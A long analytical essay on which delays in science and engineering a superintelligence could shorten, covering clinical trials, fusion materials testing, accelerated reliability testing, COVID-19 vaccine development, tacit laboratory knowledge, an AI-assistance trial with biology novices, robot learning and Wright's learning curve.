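Physical laws limit how fast some processes can go. When a US Army team bounced a radio signal off the Moon in 1946, the echo came back after about two and a half seconds, because radio waves travel at the speed of light. Nobody can shorten that delay, and a signal from a probe near another star would take years to reach us. Diffusion and cooling also obey physical laws, but they take less time in thinner objects. A block twice as thick takes about four times as long to cool. In the 1930s, the glassmaker Corning cooled the five-metre mirror for the Palomar telescope over about ten months so that it wouldn't crack. Today's 8.4-metre mirrors cool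 in about three months, because their makers cast them as a honeycomb with thin walls.

Other waits come from the current method. In the 1970s, a biologist who needed many copies of a piece of DNA put it into bacteria and grew them overnight. The polymerase chain reaction, which Kary Mullis invented in 1983, removed the need for this wait without making bacteria grow faster. It uses an enzyme to copy DNA in a test tube, and thirty rounds of doubling make about a billion copies in a couple of hours.

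Rules and caution cause the rest of the delay. Researchers spent 12 years getting regulators to accept bone density, which a scan can measure, as a stand-in for fractures in trials of osteoporosis drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

Most long projects contain all three kinds of wait, and it is often hard to say where one ends and the next begins.

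### Long-term outcomes in human trials

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that clinical trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that this confuses how likely a drug is to work with how long it takes to find out, and gives osteoporosis as an example. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and results in these rats predict human results so well that about 84 per cent of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, against 58 per cent for diseases in general. Yet those trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few people break a bone in any one year, so researchers must wait for enough fractures to compare the groups.

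Much of that wait could shrink. The number of fractures depends roughly on the number of people multiplied by their years in the trial, so 48,000 people followed for one year give about as many as 12,000 followed for four. A superintelligence with enough money could recruit the larger group, pick people at higher risk, or design a drug so effective that fewer fractures would be enough to show it works.

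A one-year trial shows only what a drug does in a year. Alendronate, a common bone drug, went on sale in 1995. About ten years later, doctors began to report an unusual fracture of the thighbone in women who had taken it for a long time. The fracture is rare, and for most patients the drug prevents many more fractures than it causes, but the risk grows with years of use. A one-year trial would probably have missed it, no matter how many people took part.

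Researchers can also measure a stand-in that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures, but the stand-in can improve when the patient doesn't. In 1990 Lawrence Riggs and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported a four-year trial of sodium fluoride, which raised bone density in the spine by about 35 per cent. The women who took it broke about as many vertebrae as those who didn't, and broke other bones more often. Scientists could trust bone density for other kinds of drug only because long trials had compared it with fractures. A superintelligence might find better stand-ins in old trial records, but for a new kind of drug someone would still have to check the stand-in against what eventually happened to patients.

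### Radiation damage in fusion reactors

A fusion power plant that burns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases 80 per cent of its energy as fast neutrons. These knock atoms in the surrounding steel out of place. Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom (dpa), so at 20 dpa the neutrons have displaced each atom 20 times on average. The neutrons also produce helium, which collects in bubbles inside the steel and can make it brittle.

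The damage grows roughly in proportion to the neutron energy that has reached each square metre, as *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026) assumes. Testing how steel behaves at 20 dpa therefore requires the full dose of neutrons, delivered either slowly or quickly. *Reducing Risk and Accelerating Delivery of a Neutron Source* (2014) puts the damage to the innermost wall of a demonstration plant at 15 dpa per year at full power. If the plant runs 30 per cent of the time, the wall reaches 20 dpa in a little over four years.

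A strong enough neutron source could do this faster, but no suitable one existed as of 2020, according to *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020). Neutrons from ordinary fission reactors have less energy and produce much less helium for the same displacement damage. American fusion researchers wanted a source that would deliver more than 10 dpa a year, which would bring samples to 20 dpa within two years.

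Most of the delay in testing steel for fusion has so far come from not having the machine. *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials* (2014) gives a European target of irradiating steel samples to 30 dpa by 2026. In September 2026, builders near Granada in Spain were still preparing the ground for IFMIF-DONES, an accelerator that will supply fusion-like neutrons (Europa Press, *Comienzan en Escúzar (Granada) las obras del edificio*). The building should be ready for its final components at the end of 2029 (Europa Press, *El Ayuntamiento de Escúzar (Granada) concede licencia de obras*). Better engineers with more money could presumably have built the accelerator years ago.

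Planners have already shortened the test by changing the reactor. They originally wanted to test steel to about 150 dpa, the damage of a full lifetime, which takes ten years even at 15 dpa a year without a break. *FAFNIR* (2014), a proposal for a simpler neutron source, says this is no longer the main aim, because the first wall of the European demonstration plant would probably take about 20 dpa before engineers replaced it. That cut the required dose more than sevenfold. Swelling and some other kinds of damage also level off above about 10 dpa, so a shorter test can reveal much of what a longer one would.

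Beams of heavy ions are much faster still and can do years' worth of displacement damage in days, but they penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre. They also hit so often that displaced atoms have less time to move back between hits, so the steel may end up in a different state after the same number of displacements. *A facility for thermo-mechanical characterization of fusion magnet materials* (2025) describes how researchers at MIT have made such tests more informative by measuring how well copper conducts heat at 30 degrees above absolute zero while ions are striking it. FAFNIR was meant partly to check ion and fission tests against fusion-like neutrons.

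A superintelligence might need only a few neutron results to learn how to correct the ion results. It could then screen thousands of steels with ion beams. But it would have to wait for those first neutron results, probably a year or two after the source started, or longer if the first steels failed in an unexpected way.

### Fatigue and creep

Metal cracks if it is bent back and forth enough times, which engineers call fatigue. The number of bends usually matters more than the time they take, so testers can bend the metal faster. At 50 cycles a second, a million cycles take about five hours and a hundred million take about 20 days, according to *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006). Ten billion cycles would take more than six years at that speed, but ultrasonic machines, which run at about 20,000 cycles a second, can finish them in about six days.

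Running a fatigue test faster stops helping once the speed changes what happens to the metal. Fast bending heats the specimen, and a hot specimen may crack sooner than a cool one. Corrosion also depends on elapsed time. A bridge near the sea rusts even when no lorries are crossing it, so a machine that simulates 30 years of lorry traffic in a month leaves out almost all of that rust.

Creep is harder to speed up. A steam pipe under constant pressure at 550 °C stretches slowly and may burst after many years. Power station designers commonly want to know how much stress a steel can bear for 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science kept a piece of steel under load for over forty years, starting in 1969.

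Most tests use extra heat to save time. A common rule of thumb, the Larson–Miller relation, says that for a given stress this quantity stays the same:

T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the number of hours before the steel breaks. By this rule, a steel that would last 100,000 hours at 550 °C would last about 3,700 hours, or five months, at 600 °C.

A superhuman designer could often avoid needing a precise answer by leaving wide margins, as exploratory engineers do. It could make the pipe thicker or run it cooler, and accept a heavier or less efficient plant. But it could not learn by reasoning alone how a new alloy's internal structure changes over ten years, unless it could simulate those changes more reliably than anyone can now.

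### Accelerated testing

Many failures have an energy barrier, as chemical reactions do, so heat brings them on sooner. The Arrhenius formula gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours of ordinary use that one hour of the test stands for:

AF = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy, which is the height of the barrier. For electronics, engineers usually state it in electronvolts (eV). Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin.

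Suppose a chip will run at 55 °C (328 K), its maker tests it at 125 °C (398 K), and the activation energy is 0.7 eV. Then E/k is about 8,120, and 1/328 − 1/398 is about 0.000536. Their product is about 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 78, so a 1,000-hour (six-week) test is equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

Chip makers do this routinely. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* gives an acceleration factor of 77 for these temperatures and 258 for a test at 150 °C. According to Texas Instruments, most modern chips are tested for 300 hours (12.5 days) at 150 °C, which by the same formula is also equivalent to nearly nine years of use.

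The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. If it were 0.5 eV instead of 0.7, the factor would be 22, and the 1,000 hours would correspond to only about two and a half years. Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures and measuring how quickly lifetime falls as temperature rises. They can run these tests side by side, and they can measure gradual decline instead of waiting for failures. In one test of light-emitting diodes that Escobar and Meeker describe, no diode had failed by the end, so the researchers estimated lifetimes from how fast the diodes dimmed.

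### When the method misleads

Heat can start a process that would never occur in normal use. An egg that spoils after some weeks in a refrigerator doesn't spoil faster in boiling water, because it cooks. In the diode test, a new kind of failure appeared at the most severe setting, 130 °C with the higher current. Engineers who included those results calculated physically impossible lifetimes for normal use. *Development of an Accelerated Test Methodology* (2017), a study of outdoor weathering in plastics, left out the results at 55 °C and 75 per cent humidity, partly because a faulty controller might have overheated some specimens and made them fail differently.

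The opposite mistake is to miss a process that heat speeds up only a little. Suppose the chip can also fail through corrosion, which has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and takes 5,000 hours at 125 °C. In the hot test, the 0.7 eV failure occurs after 1,000 hours, so nobody notices the corrosion. At 55 °C the corrosion is only about 6.5 times slower, and it destroys the chip after about 32,000 hours. That is less than four years, when the engineers expected nearly nine.

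Engineers developed steels containing about 12 per cent chromium for hotter power stations. Extrapolations from shorter tests suggested that these steels would stay strong for 100,000 hours. In longer tests, the fine particles that strengthened some of these steels dissolved and coarser ones formed, and the steels weakened much sooner than expected. Authorities had to lower the design limits.

The formula also gives absurd answers if someone applies it too far from the test conditions. Electronics Cooling (2017) calculates that a memory device that should last 10 years at 85 °C would last about 3,800 years at 45 °C. Something else would presumably break it long before then. The reliability engineer Ralph Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, thought an acceleration factor of 10 reasonable but said that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination".

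Chip makers use acceleration factors of 77 and more anyway. They have decades of records on similar products, and Escobar and Meeker accept such experience as a justification when nobody fully understands the physics. Builders of a new technology would have no such records, so they could trust only smaller factors, at least until some of their machines had been running for years.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

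The development of the COVID-19 vaccines is probably the fastest large compression of a development timeline on record. China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, according to *Expedited COVID-19 vaccine trials*. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech began the large trial of their vaccine on 27 July, and Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence appeared. A new vaccine usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and the previous record was about five, for mumps, according to *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine*. Most commentators in early 2020 had expected 12 to 18 months.

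Developers overlapped steps that they normally take one after another, combining early trial phases or starting one phase before the previous one had finished. Companies and governments also paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In *Disease X ver1.0*, a team in Queensland, Australia, described this plan and called it financially risky. The team abandoned its own vaccine that December, after some volunteers falsely tested positive for HIV.

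They shortened other steps. Tests in cells and animals usually take 18 to 30 months, but the first volunteers received their injections after about nine weeks, while animal tests continued. Regulators reviewed results as they arrived, and work almost never paused while companies looked for money. For emergency use, the American regulator accepted about two months of safety follow-up instead of the six required for full approval. The longer follow-up came later, as the trial continued after people began to receive the vaccine.

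The biological steps took as long as usual. Pfizer's volunteers waited three weeks between doses and Moderna's four, and their immune systems needed another week or two to respond fully. Then the researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch Covid-19. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo, and its final analysis rested on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Infections were common during the pandemic, which shortened the wait. If the disease had been ten times rarer, collecting the same evidence would have taken ten times as many people or ten times as long.

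Amodei says the COVID vaccine took nine months to approve, which is about right counting from the first injection, and that two would arguably have been enough. But the large trial alone needed three weeks between doses and two months of follow-up, or nearly three months. Regulators could have approved the vaccine in two months only by accepting less evidence about safety, which might have been the right choice in a pandemic.

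Much of the work was also done before the pandemic. Researchers had studied the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and already knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. *The early landscape of coronavirus disease 2019 vaccine development* records that Oxford University had tested the carrier for its vaccine in human trials against MERS, influenza and tuberculosis. Chemists had spent decades learning to make messenger RNA that the body would tolerate. If the design took two days, a faster thinker could have saved at most two days in 2020, but a better one might have saved years in the preceding decades, when few people thought messenger RNA worth funding.

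### Telling a hard wait from a soft one

A simple way to test whether a wait is soft is to imagine the project with unlimited money, staff, machines and permission. If the wait would shrink, it is soft, as were the gaps between vaccine trials and most of the delay in building a neutron source. If the wait would remain, it may still be soft, because another method might avoid the step, as the polymerase chain reaction avoided the need to grow bacteria.

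The waits that are hardest to shorten are those for learning what happens over many years, such as whether a weld will hold for thirty years or a drug will harm people after five. An accelerated test can give an early result, but only if it causes the same kind of failure as the slow version, and people usually know that it does because somebody has compared the two. Nobody has made that comparison for the newest technologies, so their waits are the hardest to shorten.

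Builders don't always have to wait for these processes to finish. If the fusion reactor's wall is replaced at 20 dpa, nobody needs to know how the steel would behave at 150 dpa. Aircraft makers put a test airframe through simulated flights while the first planes are carrying passengers, and the test only has to stay ahead of the oldest plane in service. In such cases, the wait limits how long people can rely on a machine, but not when they can first use it. This works when a part is easy to replace or gives warning before it fails. It doesn't work for a store of nuclear waste that has to stay sealed for 10,000 years, or for a probe on its way to another star, which nobody can repair.

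## Know-how that is not written down

A test teaches researchers something only if they can carry it out properly, and published instructions often leave out part of what they need. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, described this unwritten part in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summed it up by saying that we know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip over steers towards the side she is falling to, and the turn holds her up. At speed v and a lean of angle θ, the turn that balances her has a radius of

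r = v²/(g tan θ)

where g is the strength of gravity. If she leans 5 degrees at 5 metres per second, she needs a turn of about 29 metres, and at half that speed about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that the reader needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge exists only in the practice of a group, and people acquire it by taking part. Riding in traffic needs this third kind, because the cyclist has to judge what a driver's wave or hesitation means. *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, by the economist Lynne Kiesling, quotes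 Collins's view that Polanyi made the subject "seem more mysterious than it is".

A superintelligence could in principle acquire relational knowledge by asking people, watching them work or testing the details they left out. It could acquire somatic knowledge by practising with a body of its own, or by using formulas that people can't apply fast enough. In 2011 the Japanese robot builder Masahiko Yamaguchi showed a small humanoid that kept its balance on a bicycle by steering.

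Collective knowledge is the disputed kind. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's 2013 review of Collins's book on the subject, explains that Collins places it in society rather than in any one person. Collins thinks it separates people from machines. In 2001 he wrote that people could pass on the ability to speak a language acceptably only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write fluently from enormous numbers of examples, without being given the rules. That weakens the claim that machines cannot pick up a group's habits, but the models needed those examples, and hardly anyone has recorded laboratory work on that scale.

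### What laboratories could not learn from papers

In 1971 Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had run the first one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The hard part is sending a strong electrical pulse evenly through the gas before the discharge collapses into a spark. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

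For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at the seven British laboratories he could find, and later at the five North American ones that had helped bring the TEA laser to Britain. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked there. Even then, first attempts often failed because the people they learned from didn't know which details mattered.

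In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes an unwritten detail of building a laser. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser knew to mount the capacitor close to the electrode on a metal frame.

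A superintelligence could probably have found this fault without a visit. A wire's inductance is roughly proportional to its length, and the time the pulse takes to build up grows with the square root of the inductance. Shortening the wire from a metre to ten centimetres therefore makes the pulse build up about three times faster. Physicists had known these relations for over a century. The British teams could have done this calculation too, but they had no reason to suspect that wire more than a hundred other features, and a fast enough thinker could have checked them all.

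Calculation would have helped less with the later version of the laser. One of its developers told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Builders also wasted effort on details that didn't matter. One British laboratory found it impossible to machine the electrodes as precisely as it thought necessary, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

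Laboratories withheld some of this knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always shows that the work succeeded but never lets anyone else repeat it. The British universities were also competing, and most of them kept their distance from each other. Collins estimates that one of them could have saved about six months and £2,000 on the electrodes by talking to another. Skilled teams could sometimes work out the missing knowledge themselves, however. A well-equipped British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the later version, apparently without copying it.

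The second case took much longer. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals, once struck, go on vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. Physicists express this as a quality factor,

Q = πfτ

where f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time it takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. The Russians' best figure was 400 million. For a crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, that makes τ about 53 minutes. Western physicists wanted such crystals as mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, but until 1999 they never measured a Q above about 50 million, or less than seven minutes, and some of them doubted the Russian results.

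*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow group trying to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. The group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week with them, but they still couldn't get a high reading. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford without any Russians present.

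The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any energy that leaks into the thread lowers the reading. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. They learned from their visitor to use fine silk on a very short suspension, and to grease it lightly with lard or by running it behind an ear, though some people's skin was too dry for this. He also pumped the air out for only half as long on trial runs so that he could do more of them. Above all, he kept making tiny changes for days before accepting a low reading as the crystal's true limit.

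Nearly all of this know-how was relational, meaning that it could have been written down. The Russians had even published a book that recommended pork fat for greasing the thread and included a diagram with a short thread, though a reader could easily take the diagram for a rough sketch. Collins says that no vocabulary exists for the right amount of grease, which the experimenters judged by the look of the band it left on the crystal. But someone could have weighed the thread before and after greasing and photographed the band. People leave many such things unmeasured because it is easier to show a visitor, and a machine that measured everything would not need the vocabulary.

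The Glasgow group also learned how much perseverance the experiment takes. Collins suggests that scientists include this information in their papers, and gives a made-up example in which the first success takes 165 day-long runs over 17 months and each later sample takes about seven two-hour runs. In this example, the skill reduces 165 days of work to about 14 hours. A superintelligence without the skill could still get the result by making the 165 runs, and could make them at the same time on several sets of apparatus if the runs didn't depend on each other. An Australian group mentioned in July 1999 that it had independently confirmed the Russian result, using tungsten wire.

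Two decades is a poor measure of how long the skill took to transfer, because few groups tried and the Cold War kept them apart. Once the Glasgow and Moscow groups began to visit each other, it took about a year. Scientists still disagree about how much this kind of contact matters in general. *A little knowledge* (2014), a *Nature* editorial that discusses the sapphire dispute, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) watched psychologists repeat earlier studies and found that the work made them think harder about what counts as the same experiment and how much depends on skill. Repeating a study thus makes some of the unwritten knowledge explicit.

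### Losing a skill

Know-how that lives only in people can disappear when they retire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that the know-how for nuclear weapons could be lost this way, even though governments have documented the technology heavily. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and reviving them would partly mean inventing them again. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

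The United States government unintentionally tested a small part of this claim when it decided in 2000 to resume making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant. The plant opened about a year late, the agency found problems in final batches of the material in March 2007, and the programme fell a year behind, at an extra cost of $69 million. An internal review of an earlier programme had already warned against assuming that work done before could be done again.

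The auditors blamed management at least as much as lost know-how. The agency had a pilot plant to practise in but stopped funding it for a time. The one-year delay in opening the main plant almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reads the report as evidence of mismanagement rather than missing expertise. But in a reply that the center also published, the agency said retirements had made it harder to rebuild the process.

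Technicians remade Fogbank from the old records, but it came out purer than the original. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an impurity in the original turned out to be essential, so the technicians had to change the process to restore it. If the original workers never knew that the impurity mattered, even a complete set of interviews with them would have missed it. The agency did make the material again, which partly supports the conclusion of Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* that it only had to give the work more emphasis. But this took eight years from the agency's decision, even though it had records, money and a process that had worked before.

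### A trial of AI advice in the laboratory

The most capable AI systems are better at giving advice than at handling objects, so it matters how far advice alone can replace hands-on teaching. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five biology tasks without a teacher. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

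The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with AI moderately reducing the chance of success, more than doubling it, or anything in between. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

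The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows things that text can't. Collins's laser builders in 1971 had no such videos, so some of the knowledge they could get only by travelling may now be much easier to obtain. The researchers had expected growing cells to be harder, because they thought it depended on skills that people normally learn from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the group without AI managed it. Some of the AI group's difficulties had little to do with tacit knowledge. The models often recommended the wrong materials, which better models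 might not do.

The result is weak evidence about later models and weaker evidence about superintelligence. The participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the study ended. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access never showed the models a picture of their work. A superhuman system could watch through a camera and correct each movement, or advise experts, who would notice its mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

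### Machines that record and share skill

A superintelligence could also use robots instead of human workers. Their cameras and force sensors would record every grip and movement, including things that people do without noticing. Because a robot's skill is software, its owner can copy it to thousands of other robots overnight, whereas each human apprentice has to learn from the beginning.

Researchers have shown on a small scale that robots can pool what they learn, and that a skill can carry over between different robot bodies, at least for simple tasks. In 2016 a Google team had up to 14 robot arms practise picking up objects and pooled the data from about 800,000 attempts over two months. In 2023 a group of institutions combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Across several laboratories, a model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the methods each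 laboratory had developed for its own robot.

Dexterity has improved more slowly. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. It solved only 60 per cent of scrambles that needed 15 rotations and 20 per cent of the hardest, which needed 26. By late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had robots that folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso, and that improved by practising on real objects. These jobs are much more varied, but they tolerate small errors that a delicate experiment might not.

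Laboratory work is particularly hard for robots. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Science Laboratory Requires the Integration of Cognitive and Embodied AI*, point out that most research on robot handling used solid, opaque objects in simple settings, whereas laboratory work involves clear glass, which cameras see poorly, and very small amounts of liquid. Automated laboratories such as the A-Lab avoid much of this difficulty by following fixed routines. The paper argues for a research programme and reports no tests of its own, so it shows robots' weaknesses in mid-2025 but not how long they will last.

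For *Beyond the Desk* (2026), Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work, including fusion researchers who handle delicate fuel capsules with fine tools. The scientists doubted that AI could match their tacit knowledge, and the paper adds that video would not capture whether a capsule feels right. That is a fair objection to learning from video, but a force sensor in the tool would record the feel as numbers. Most of the scientists also had chatbots in mind, so their doubts are weak evidence about robots. They did want AI to keep track of what everyone in the laboratory knows, which would preserve some of the knowledge now lost when students leave.

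A recording helps only if somebody already has the skill. Nobody has ever run a nanofactory, so robots would have to learn to run one by trial and error, as the first laser builders did. They could learn faster than people. A thousand robots practising 20 hours a day together get as much practice in a day as a person gets in ten years of full-time work. This helps greatly with gripping and pouring, where a robot sees at once whether it has succeeded. It helps much less where each attempt takes a week to show a result, as it might with a cell culture, because each correction has to wait for the result of the previous attempt.

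## Learning by making: how cost and yield improve with output

Factories also improve with practice. In the 1930s the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that whenever the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for one more aircraft fell by about 20 per cent. Many other products have since shown a similar pattern, which people call the learning curve or Wright's law:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

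The cost of the nth unit is C(n) = C(1)n^(−b), where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, n is cumulative output (the number of units made so far), and b sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), a factor called the progress ratio. For Wright's aircraft the ratio was 0.8, so b was about 0.32 and the learning rate, the fall in cost per doubling, was 20 per cent.

Suppose a product with a 20 per cent learning rate has to become ten times cheaper. The number of doublings it needs is log 0.1 / log 0.8, or about 10.3, so cumulative output must grow to 2^10.3, or roughly 1,280 times its starting level. Other learning rates give very different answers:

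| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings for a tenfold fall | Growth in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 3.8 million-fold |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,280-fold |
| 26% | 7.6 | 200-fold |
| 30% | 6.5 | 88-fold |

In the formula, cost depends on how many times cumulative output has doubled, however long that takes. When each doubling cuts cost by 20 per cent, a tenfold fall takes about 31 years if cumulative output doubles every three years, but only about ten months if it doubles every month. Going from ten units to 12,800 is also much easier than going from a million to 1.28 billion, though the formula gives the same fall in cost for both. The formula takes the cost of the first unit as given, but builders of new kinds of plant often badly misestimate it.

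### How well the curve predicts

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law against five other rules, using cost and output records for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, it fitted each rule to the data up to some past year and compared the rule's forecasts with later costs. Wright's law forecast costs best, closely followed by a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of output. A rule based only on annual output, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules.

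Wright's and Moore's laws predict costs almost equally well because output usually grows at a steady rate. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative output n grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to n^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with b = m/g. A product's cost can therefore fit Wright's law perfectly even if making more of the product doesn't lower its cost. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

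Nagy and colleagues point out that if output suddenly started growing much faster, Wright's law would predict that costs fall faster too, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. Their data had no good examples of such a jump, so the laws have hardly been tested under the conditions that a superintelligence would create by building factories quickly.

Learning rates vary widely. A 2020 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium gives 10 to 20 per cent as typical across industries, but some technologies get more expensive as output grows. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, note that nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as companies built more of them, though South Korea seems to have lowered its costs with experience. They also warn that nobody can measure a learning rate for a technology that hardly exists.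 Cost estimators have to assume one, as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does for parts of fusion plants.

Solar modules have one of the fastest and longest records of prices falling as output grows. ITRPV (2026), a yearly roadmap that manufacturers and research institutes compile, puts the fall at 26 per cent per doubling of cumulative output between 1976 and 2025, and Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives 26.7 per cent. Manufacturers shipped 706 GW of modules in 2025 at about $0.09 per watt, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. The world had installed about 3,000 GW by the end of that year, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026).

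If the price of solar modules keeps falling 26 per cent with each doubling of output, another tenfold fall would take about 200 times as many modules as the world has now, or some 600,000 GW. These would produce several times as much energy as people use today, so demand would run out first unless the economy grew enormously. The Reflective Disequilibrium post considers such growth and estimates that if the world produced 5,000 times as much solar energy, costs would fall about 15-fold at a 20 per cent learning rate and about 75-fold at 30 per cent. It adds that extreme automation could bring much larger price falls.

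These figures are for price, which can move differently from cost. The ITRPV estimate of the learning rate has risen from 24.9 per cent two editions ago, but PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes the steep price falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and fierce competition. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) gives solar panels a 20 per cent learning rate, a doubling of production about every three years, and a 90 per cent fall in cost over the past decade, but these figures don't fit together. At that learning rate, the decade's just over three doublings would have cut costs by only about half, so either the learning rate was much higher or much of the fall had other causes.

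### Whether output causes the fall

Research, larger factories or cheaper materials could all lower costs while output happens to be rising. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain why these causes are hard to separate. Lower prices attract buyers, so falling costs can raise output, just as rising output can lower costs. Costs may also fall because of knowledge from other industries. Economists can try to account for this by adding a time trend to their statistical models, but when output grows steadily, cumulative output and time rise together and economists can't separate their effects.

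American production during the Second World War avoids much of this problem. The armed forces bought what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and output rose very fast and then fell. Ford's M-20 armoured car went into production in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling. This suggests that labour hours per car depended more on the number of cars already built than on the number built each month.

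Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime records. A time trend explained about a third of the fall in hours per unit across 152 series on labour in aircraft, ships and vehicles. It explained about 60 per cent of the fall in cost for more than 500 military products, and 54 per cent of the fall in contract prices. They conclude that experience and time mattered about equally.

The curve is less steep once the statistics allow for time. The estimate for labour then implies a fall of about 14 per cent per doubling, so a tenfold reduction would take about 40,000 times the output instead of 1,280 times. For the military products the fall was only about 4 per cent per doubling. If superintelligence only made factories produce faster, costs would probably fall less than the usual learning curves suggest. But "time" here covers everything that lowered costs regardless of how many units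 a factory had made, including research elsewhere, which superintelligence could also speed up.

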